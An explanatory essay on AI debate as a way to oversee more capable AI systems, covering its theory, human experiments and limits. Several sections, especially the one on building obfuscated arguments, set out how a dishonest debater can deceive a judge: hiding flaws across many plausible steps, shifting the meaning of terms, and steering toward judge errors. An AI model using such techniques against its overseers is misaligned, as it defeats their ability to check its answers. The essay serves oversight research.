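# Whether AI debate can surface knowledge a human judge cannot understand

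## What is AI debate, and in what ways can a judge fail to understand?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge reads the exchange and decides which one wins, and the winner earns the reward. The judge is a person, or a weaker model standing in for a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the primary approaches to this problem. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, where even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly.

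The 2018 proposal starts by sorting tasks by difficulty. For some tasks, such as picking up a block, a person can show the machine what to do. For harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person can't perform the task but can easily recognise when it is done well. For still harder tasks, the person can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. One could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, and so may the objection to that criticism. In debate, two systems continue this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

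### The rules, and what they are for

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's errors pass. Under the original rules, the debaters may choose the same answer, but experimenters usually assign opposite ones, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one.

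The debaters are normally two copies of one model, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Using copies also allows self-play, the technique behind superhuman Go programs, in which a model trains against itself and each improvement on one side forces the other to improve. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

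Debate is meant mainly as a way to train a model, rather than a procedure to run whenever a hard question comes up. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, made this point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A single transcript gives little reason to believe the winner, since the loser may have missed the decisive criticism. But if true answers win more reliably than false ones over many debates, training a model to win should produce one that gives true answers. After training, the model can state its answer without debating. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, because another model can learn to imitate human verdicts and score most of them.

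OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the proposal, describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise tests debate mainly as a source of reward labels, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. When debate is used for training, a judge's consistent blind spot affects more than one answer, because the model learns to exploit it.

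### One path through a tree

The standard illustration, from Irving and colleagues, is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge could have felt sure at two earlier points, before considering the passport and before learning of the faster service. The debate therefore continues until a debater has nothing useful left to say, however confident the judge feels before then.

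The debate leaves out most of what is relevant to the choice, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, and the fact that Hawaii is warm and part of the United States. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, so switching counts as defeat. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls on psychologists and others to study the human side of such schemes, describes another way the same debate could have gone. Alice says Bali is too hot, and her opponent replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says Alaska is warm in the summer, and her opponent points out that it is January, so Alaska loses again. A skilled Alice would have foreseen this and picked her best argument, so when the passport argument fails, the judge has some evidence that her other arguments would have failed too.

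The underlying structure is an argument tree. At the top sits a claim, say that Bali is the best destination. Below it are the sub-claims that support it, about travel documents, climate and cost, and each of these splits again until the pieces are small enough for the judge to decide directly. Those last pieces are leaf claims: "expedited service takes two weeks" is one, if the judge can look it up. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described one debater as holding such a tree in its head while the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a competent search ends at a sound leaf, that speaks for the whole tree. (The argument tree differs a little from the game tree, which contains every move the debaters could make.)

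Even an argument that looks like one long chain can take this form. A debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They keep repeating this step on the chosen half. The full reason for an answer may be too large for anyone to read, but the judge has to read only one path through it.

### The objection

A judge sees only what a debater says, not what it knows, and can reward only statements that hold up in terms the judge can assess. Suppose a model knows the correct answer to a question but cannot justify it in those terms. The honest debater can do little except insist, and the dishonest debater can insist just as firmly, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the truth. If the judge can follow a case for the wrong answer, training favours the wrong answer. On this view, debate selects for answers that people can be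 persuaded to accept, and is most likely to miss what a superhuman system knows and its supervisors don't.

Irving and colleagues write that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. If a concept follows mechanical rules, the judge can still check that the debaters apply the rules correctly, but people constantly reason with concepts that nobody has formalised. A debater might also need a method of reasoning that people do not yet have. It would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which could be impossible.

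In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters. They observed that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer. It seems that experts can far less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence whose every step a layperson could verify. If human experts already have this difficulty, there is no obvious reason for machine experts to have less of it.

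How much harm a judge's failure to understand does depends on the goal of debate. Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism for learning anything a model knows, and by that standard debate fails whenever a piece of knowledge cannot be argued. A more modest goal is to avoid rewarding falsehood. Under the original proposal, the judge would reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable but think successful lies could be disastrous. A judge's failure to understand is therefore much less harmful when it leaves a question open than when it lets the dishonest debater win.

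### Five gaps between debater and judge

"The judge cannot assess it" covers several situations that have little in common.

A judge may be unable to answer a question only because they lack one piece of information, as when someone flips a coin and keeps it covered. Irving and colleagues note that debating the result of a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals it. Debaters can supply missing information when they have evidence that they can show the judge but cannot fake, such as a small region of an enormous photograph or a passage from a web page.

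A judge can also fail to understand an argument because it is too long. Anyone can check one receipt in a restaurant's annual accounts or add two figures, but hardly anyone can hold ten thousand receipts in mind at once. Such an argument is still human-understandable, meaning that a person could judge each step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. Debate was designed to handle long arguments, and complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation problems require, shows that under idealised assumptions a weak judge can still reach correct verdicts.

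A judge may also lack a concept but be able to learn it, like a juror in a malpractice trial who has never heard of sepsis. An expert witness may need only twenty minutes to explain it, and OpenAI likens debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. A debater who doesn't have time to teach the concept can try to restate the argument without it. But Barnes and Christiano point out that expert concepts make expert arguments compact, so removing them makes the argument longer, sometimes enormously so. A missing concept can therefore become a problem of length. Suitable judges may also be unavailable, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that some questions draw on so many specialisms that no single person has them all, even though each is learnable.

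Much practical advice comes without an argument. Filan gave the example of a father whose reason for a recommendation is sometimes just that it has worked before. Barnes gave an example from physics. One debater, having tried many similar problems, has a hunch that a problem will be easier to solve by analyzing energy than by analyzing forces, and the opponent reports the opposite experience. A debater's intuition may be excellent, but even a judge who understands energy and force well can't check it without going through all the problems that either debater has attempted.

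The last gap concerns concepts that no person could learn, so it has no true everyday example. The closest comparison is a dog living in a mortgaged house. The dog knows the house in detail, in some respects better than its owners do, but no amount of teaching will give it the concept of a mortgage. An AI system might have concepts that are similarly out of reach for people. Researchers use "ontology mismatch" for cases where a model's concepts do not line up with human ones, and "latent knowledge" for what a model uses in its predictions or plans but does not necessarily report. A mismatch need not be permanent, since people may be able to learn the concept. Whether any AI concept is beyond all human learning is an empirical question.

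These distinctions affect how far one can generalise from experiments. Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate by hiding information from the judge, so that a debater who "knows more" stands in for one who "thinks better". Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a study of this kind at New York University, in which debaters had read a story and the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. This design is convenient because the truth is easy to check afterwards. But the judge could have read the whole story in 20 to 45 minutes, and so lacked only information. Success in such a test is good evidence that debate can help a judge who is missing information, but weak evidence that it can help one who lacks the debaters' intuition or concepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own study, in which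 a weaker model judges a stronger one. The two models have similar designs and training data, and the gap between people and a superhuman AI may produce different kinds of failure.

### Two meanings of "surface"

Saying that debate surfaces a model's knowledge can mean either that the judge reaches the right verdict, so that training rewards the correct answer, or that the judge comes to understand why the answer is correct. Irving and colleagues use an imaginary proof to show that a judge can reach the right verdict without understanding why it is right.

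In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a proof that runs to thousands of pages and uses mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to four statements about objects called functors. Both accept that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies the fourth statement, that the free functor is unique. She cannot switch to attacking another statement, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth statement follows from the other three, and so correctly awards the win to Bob without being able to explain what the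 lemma means.

Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling, and the worry is reasonable. People may be bad at checking inferences full of words they do not know, and a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Barnes told Filan that the judge of such a debate does not end up understanding why the answer is correct. The judge can conclude only that the answer is right if every unchallenged claim was true. That condition holds only if the opponent was alert and able enough to challenge whatever was false.

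A correct verdict is enough for training, but a person who has to act on an answer may also want to understand it, and the feeling of having understood can be manipulated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how a judge can verify a true proposition and still absorb a slanted interpretation of it because of how a debater framed truthful evidence.

Bowman works on a version of debate that requires the judge to understand the arguments. The judge should settle a question with confidence only after receiving fully satisfactory reasons, and may declare the odds even when one debater clearly argued better. Many debates will then end without a result, which Bowman accepts in return for being able to trust the results that debates do produce. The requirement also limits which questions the method can settle. If the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for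 any human judge, Bowman says, "we're stuck". The 2018 proposal was aimed at arguments that complex.

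## How can a judge reach the right verdict on an argument too large to follow?

The main reply to the objection is that a judge can settle a very large question by deciding one small claim, if a capable opponent chooses that claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Anyone who knows some arithmetic can check whether one number is prime, but counting the primes in a long range takes an enormous number of such checks.

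Suppose Alice states how many primes there are between 1 and 1,048,576. The correct figure is 82,025, but the judge doesn't know that. Alice must also give a figure for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice splits it the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left. Because 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20, this takes 20 splits. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

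In a shorter example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She says that four are between 1 and 8 and three are between 9 and 16. Bob disputes the three. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. She claims one in 13 and 14 and another in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the second, so Alice has to name the prime, and she says it is 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5. Alice could have chosen a different place for the extra prime, but her total required her to put it somewhere in the range. If she had claimed six and given the true count for each part, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

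The argument tree for the longer range has 1,048,576 leaf claims, one for each number. A person who spent a minute on each would need almost two years without sleep. As judge of the debate, the same person does 20 additions and one check. Doubling the range adds one level to the tree. A tree with 300 levels has more leaves than the observable universe has atoms, but a debate reaches a leaf in 300 splits.

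All of this saving comes from Bob's choices. If exactly one leaf is false, a judge who picks a leaf at random has less than one chance in a million of finding it, and so does Bob if he tosses a coin at every split. Bob reaches the false leaf in 20 moves because he knows at each level which half is wrong, and the theory assumes he has this knowledge.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists can state exactly which questions a debate of this kind can settle. They sort problems by how the time or memory required grows with n, the length of the question. A polynomial amount grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³, and an exponential amount grows like 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible.

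P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence is hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed list takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

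PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one, because a machine can go through the numbers in order and remember only its place and the running total. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is another. A "yes" answer to a PSPACE problem need not come with short evidence. For example, there is no known short proof that the first player can force a win at Go, whereas a list of names is enough to prove that 300 people are friends.

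Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Theorists strongly suspect that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P and NP do. In late November 2026, just after AI systems had proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ, the complexity theorist Aaronson put his confidence in the conjecture at 96 per cent (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). This matters for debate because, if P and PSPACE were equal, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer alone every question that the basic form of debate can settle.

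### Why best play reaches PSPACE

To prove a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. It takes the question q and the debaters' statements as input and outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice wins if H outputs 1, and Bob wins if it outputs 0.

With no debate, the judge H answers the question q alone and can solve only problems in P. If Alice can make one statement, x, she can win if there is an x for which H(q, x) = 1. This is the definition of NP, with x as the evidence. Irving and colleagues compare the first case to training a model on correct answers that people supply, and the second to rewarding a model for answers that people can recognise as good.

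Next let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice can now force a win if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y, which logicians write as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. She plays that x, and Bob has no winning reply. If there is no such x, Bob can answer whatever she plays with a y that makes H output 0. So when both sides play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true, even though H evaluates only one x and one y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula, and the same reasoning applies.

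In a simple game, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or two counters from a board, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Alice moves first with four counters on the board and claims that she can force a win. This means she has a first move after which, whatever Bob does, she can take the last counter. The claim is true because she can take one counter, leaving three, and then take whatever Bob leaves. If the game starts with three counters, the claim is false because Bob can always clear the board after her first move. A judge who only watches who takes the last counter will reach the right verdict in both games, and in a game with a thousand counters, without discovering that the player to move loses whenever the number of counters is a multiple of three. Similarly, a novice who can recognise legal moves and count the final score can judge a game of Go between players whose moves the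 novice could never have assessed.

Every PSPACE problem can be turned into such a game. A PSPACE problem can be solved by a machine whose complete state fits into m bits, where m is polynomial in n, so the machine has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has not answered "yes" after 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it is in a loop and never will. Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting state to "yes" within 2ᵐ steps. She writes down the state it is in halfway, which takes only m bits. Bob chooses the first or second half, and Alice writes down the halfway state of that half. After m rounds, two states one step apart remain, and H checks whether the machine's rules lead from one to the other. If Alice's claim is true, she can give the true halfway state each time and win whatever Bob chooses. If it is false, her claim about at least one half must be false whatever state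 she writes down, and Bob picks that half.

The debate over primes had the same structure, with numbers in place of machine states. A computation of 2ᵐ steps takes only 2m moves to debate. This implies the theorem of Irving and colleagues that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Debate in this form cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with enough memory to hold one transcript can work out who wins by trying every line of play one at a time, remembering only the current one.

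Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect any trainable system to achieve all of PSPACE. They also found that the halving method fails when each step involves chance. Suppose Alice reports that a simulated coin came up heads a thousand times in a row. The whole sequence is extremely improbable, but each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob has no false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem. But they doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

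### Cross-examination and NEXP

In the halving debate, Alice must be able to write down the machine's whole state. If the state is too large, she can only partly describe it, and a dishonest Alice can change what her description means during the debate. Barnes's group at OpenAI saw this problem in practice when people debated a physics problem about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air when that helped, and the ice alone when the honest debater attacked a different step.

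The group's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires that the copies cannot communicate, and calls this setup natural for language models. It would be awkward to arrange with people, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as needed.

Questioning separate copies of a debater can expose a false claim that would survive an ordinary debate. Suppose Alice claims that a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short formula determines which countries are neighbours, but nobody could write out the colouring. In an ordinary debate, Bob might name two neighbours and ask for their colours. Alice could answer "red" and "blue" for any pair, even if no valid colouring exists, because she can choose the colours afresh each time.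 Under cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first country and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows which border he is testing, so each has to answer from a plan fixed beforehand. If no valid colouring exists, every such plan gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob can predict the copies' answers, so he asks about that pair, and the judge only has to compare two colours. If the copies answer the same question differently, Bob can show the judge that contradiction instead.

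In theory, cross-examination extends debate with a polynomial-time judge from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence, such as the colouring of the giant map, that a machine can check in exponential time, even if the evidence is exponentially long. With cross-examination, the advantage over a judge working alone does not depend on any unproved conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P.

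### How little the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far too long for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count how many bits of the transcript and the input a judge must read to reach the correct verdict. They call this minimum the problem's debate query complexity.

Their simplest result concerns circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output contradicts Alice's answer. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, about a million, Bob needs 20 bits to name one. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value Alice wrote for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, for a total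 of 23 bits. If it is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1, she loses. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits and doesn't need to know what the circuit as a whole is for.

The same method works on longer debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step instead of doing the whole calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove that a judge who reads O(log n) bits (at most a constant multiple of log n) can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the machine also receives a polynomial amount of advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

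A judge can't get by with reading many fewer bits than this. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places, so a judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ possible places to look. If every one of a million input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at any of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, the formula gives 43, which is still very few.

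Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though, because comparing three bits takes a moment while deciding whether a study has a serious flaw may take a morning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* comes closer to such cases by letting a computation include questions to a human judge. With cross-examination, the judge has to answer only a constant number of those questions, however long a polynomial-time computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few questions as their theory predicts.

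### Fortnite in 1800

A thought experiment applies the reply to a question outside mathematics. Someone plays the online video game Fortnite in the morning, travels back to 1800, and has to persuade a stranger that they played it. An opponent with the same modern knowledge argues that they did not. The traveller's task looks hopeless because the stranger has never heard of power stations, screens, computers or the internet.

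The answer from debate's defenders is that the stranger doesn't have to understand any of these. Some argument tree leads from the existence of video games down to claims that a person in 1800 already accepts or could easily test. The tree might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, but the opponent has to choose one place to attack it. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the debate might narrow to whether two balloons rubbed on hair will repel each other slightly. The stranger can try it. (The traveller would have to bring the balloons, since rubber ones date from 1824.)

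The traveller also doesn't have to prove electricity, computers and the internet one after another. As in the vacation debate, an opponent who disputes electricity and loses can't then switch to disputing the internet.

The reply is weaker on the question the stranger was actually asked. A shrewd opponent would grant every modern invention, including electricity, and say that the traveller had spent the morning asleep. Splitting the argument into smaller claims can't settle that dispute, because the evidence is two centuries away. The stranger lacks information, like the judge of a coin flip whose result stays covered. A debate can persuade the stranger that such games will exist, but the traveller needs evidence the stranger can check to support the claim about this particular morning.

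A dishonest debater can also win because the judge stops the debate too early. For example, if the physics the judge believes in is mistaken and both debaters know it, the dishonest debater can argue from the familiar theory and sound sensible immediately, while the honest debater seems to be talking nonsense. The honest debater can improve their chances by first pointing out where the familiar theory fails and then introducing the new one gradually, but the judge still has to be patient. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. If a judge's opinion still changes with every new statement at the end, the debate was too short or the method isn't working.

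### What the theorems assume

Under idealised conditions, the theorems close one of the five gaps between debater and judge, the one caused by length. They also help with a concept the judge could learn, if the debaters can replace it with a longer argument in simpler terms, as the balloons replace a course in electricity. They do not supply missing evidence or help with intuitions that nobody can put into an argument or concepts that no person could learn.

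The theorems of Irving and colleagues and of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited power, even for long arguments. Real debaters have limits, and Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater may be sure an argument is wrong but unable to find the flaw.

The theorems also assume that the judge decides leaf claims correctly, and being right on average is not enough. A judge who is right about 99.99 per cent of the leaf claims in a tree with 1,048,576 leaves still gets about 105 wrong. If the tree is sound, a dishonest opponent can steer the debate towards one of those true claims and win when the judge rejects it. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges. This helps when the judges make different mistakes, but not when they share a bias, such as accepting an argument because they already believe its conclusion. Mathematics can partly avoid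 the problem, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

The most important assumption for the objection is that human judgments already determine the right answer. Theorists represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate did the same. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the computation under debate stands for a plan in ordinary language, some of whose steps consult the oracle. For example, a plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students learn might be to collect the published studies, discard those that an expert would consider clearly flawed, and combine the rest. The theory defines the correct answer as whatever this plan produces when experts answer every question in it. Debate can find that answer while asking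 the experts very few of the questions. But if the experts would all overlook the same flaw, the answer that counts as correct contains their mistake, and a perfect debate will reproduce it.

This assumption could fail even though a person can check any single step of an AI system's computation. A neural network's output is the result of a very long series of multiplications and additions. Two debaters could keep halving that series until the judge had one multiplication to check on a calculator, but this would establish only what the network's output was. Suppose a network trained on millions of scans classifies a tumour as malignant. A debate about its arithmetic can confirm that the network gave this classification, but the patient wants to know whether the tumour is malignant. To conclude that it is, the judge also needs a reason to trust the network, and none of the multiplications provides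 one.

There may be a separate argument about the tumour itself whose every step a doctor could judge. The theorems would apply to that argument, but it could be much longer than the network's own route to the answer. If the number of steps grew as the hundredth power, which still counts as polynomial, ten steps for the network would become 10¹⁰⁰ steps for people, too many for any debater to work through. If the network relies on a pattern it learned from the scans, or on a concept doctors don't have, there may be no such argument. The debaters would then have no argument tree to search, and the theorems would give the judge no reason to believe either of them.

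## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument?

The debate over primes works only because Bob always knows which half to dispute. A debater with limited computing power may be certain that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 outline of how developers might argue that debate had made a system safe, lists a solution to this problem among the things they would still need.

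### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem in debates between people who knew physics, judged by people who did not. The questions were about set-ups such as an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The team first recruited judges online and got poor verdicts, partly because the judges paid little attention. It then added a screening test, which required judges to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Such a judge could follow an argument but was unlikely to solve the harder debate problems alone.

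Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so both sides had to set out explicit claims and then argue about one of them. Others made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the honest debater gained the right to dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Dishonest debaters could also win by overstating probabilities, because the win went to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome. If a claim had a 98 per cent chance of being true and the honest debater said so, a dishonest debater who said 99.99 per cent would win 98 times in 100. The team replaced the old rule with a scoring rule under which debaters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

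Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all these changes. An obfuscated argument has a few flawed steps among a great many sound ones. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they studied.

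A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees that contained about 30 claims when less than half filled in, and many of those claims could each have overturned the conclusion if wrong. The debaters barely disagreed about the leaf claims. At their furthest apart, one put the probability of a claim near 100 per cent and the other put it at 96. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a leaf claim, which is difficult for a layperson.

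Asking whether the argument matches the debater's real reasons doesn't help either. An honest physicist may have reached the answer by intuition, and then has to construct a different argument for a judge who doesn't share that intuition.

The evidence is a set of worked examples from one subject, without measured success rates. The team did not systematically test whether other physicists could find the flaws in the arguments. Still, capable people who wanted to win got stuck on ordinary physics problems, even with rules designed to help the honest side.

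### A number that is certainly not prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but a computer can quickly show that RSA-2048 is not prime.

A test can show that a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 7, 2⁶ = 64, which is 63 + 1. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 cannot be prime, even though the calculation doesn't identify 3 or 5 as factors. Practical tests are more elaborate, but they can also show that factors exist without revealing them.

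Now suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two sub-claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it (other than RSA-2048 itself). Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one sub-claim is false. But he can't tell which, because Alice has chosen X so that both look equally likely to be true. If Bob could reliably tell which sub-claim to dispute, he could repeat the process and factor the number. Since he can't, he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

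Bob can defend his own answer by presenting the test and a proof that it is reliable. Alice then replies just as he did, saying she can't tell which step of his proof is wrong but is sure one of them is. Whichever argument the judge follows down to a leaf claim, one debater says the claim is true and the other says it is very probably true. Every leaf claim in Bob's argument is true, and so are almost all of those in Alice's, so a judge who checks a handful will find nothing wrong with either argument.

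Barnes and Christiano do not believe this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, but Bob's failure to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. A judge who understood this could learn to reject arguments like Alice's. In the physics debates, the authors found no comparable difference for the honest debater to point to.

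### How to build an obfuscated argument

In the general recipe, the dishonest debater has a false answer to defend. It looks for a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. It should also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it makes the false answer easier to defend. The debater asserts that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process to support each assertion.

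A simple example shows how this hides the error. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. Alice claims "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, her second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, her first claim is false but her second is true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

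Alice can split both claims again with two more uncertain statements, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaf claims, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Alice can do this without knowing which claim is false, because she only has to keep choosing statements that are hard to settle. That is much less work than finding the flaw would be for Bob.

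### Why expertise does not locate the flaw

An imaginary example shows how this connects to the judge's understanding. Alice claims that a wheel with a million hinged weights will turn for ever. The weights swing outwards on one side and inwards on the other, so one side always seems heavier. Bob, a physicist, knows at once that it won't work, and he argues in two sentences that no machine can turn for ever against friction without a supply of energy.

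The judge has never learned what physicists mean by energy, so Alice argues in terms of pushes and pulls. She states how strongly each weight turns the wheel at each moment, and her figures add up to a constant turning force. Some of these figures must be wrong, but Bob's reason for rejecting the conclusion isn't about any particular weight, so he can't tell from it which figures to dispute. He could calculate every force himself if there were ten weights, but with a million he may be unable to name the error even though he is certain of the answer.

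Barnes and Christiano attribute the problem to this difference in structure. Without the expert's concepts, the argument is longer and structured differently, so the expert may be little better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. Bob could instead try to teach the judge about energy, but experts often trust a concept because of long experience with it and may not be able to prove it in simpler steps.

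The same could happen to an AI system that had learned concepts or rules of thumb for answering a question quickly. Any argument a person could follow might be so unwieldy that the system could not find an error in it. In a less severe case, an honest argument might match the system's concepts well enough that the system would notice any flaw. The judge would then have to trust the system's claim that it would notice, and a dishonest debater could make the same claim about an obfuscated argument.

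The theorems about debate are considerably weaker when neither debater can find the flaw. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. In MA, Merlin writes out a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using randomness if he wishes, and must reach the right verdict with high probability. People can therefore trust the outcome of a debate only if a debater could have written out the whole argument and someone could have checked it.

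Researchers had hoped that debate could verify an argument tree far too large for anyone to write out. If a developer can check the whole argument, there is little need for an elaborate debate, because both debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate human judgment can read every step. Barnes and Christiano did allow that debate might still work for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws, because a judge who checks steps at random has a fair chance of finding one of them.

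### Writing everything out

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* stays within this limit. Alice carries out an agreed plan and writes down every step. Bob carries out the same plan, compares his steps with hers, and names one where she went wrong. The judge then checks that step. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to carry out the plan once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Alice can't hide a flaw by asserting that a number has no factors in an enormous range, because she would have to write out the steps that show it.

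The protocol also allows for human judges who disagree with one another. It treats a human verdict as a probability, such as a three-quarters chance that an expert would call a study flawed. Small errors in these probabilities could add up, so the plan's result must not be too sensitive to them. The paper illustrates this with a survey, where one wrong answer hardly affects the share of people who said yes but changes whether the number who said yes is odd or even. The more sensitive the plan is, the more human judgments the protocol needs, though the number doesn't grow with the plan's length.

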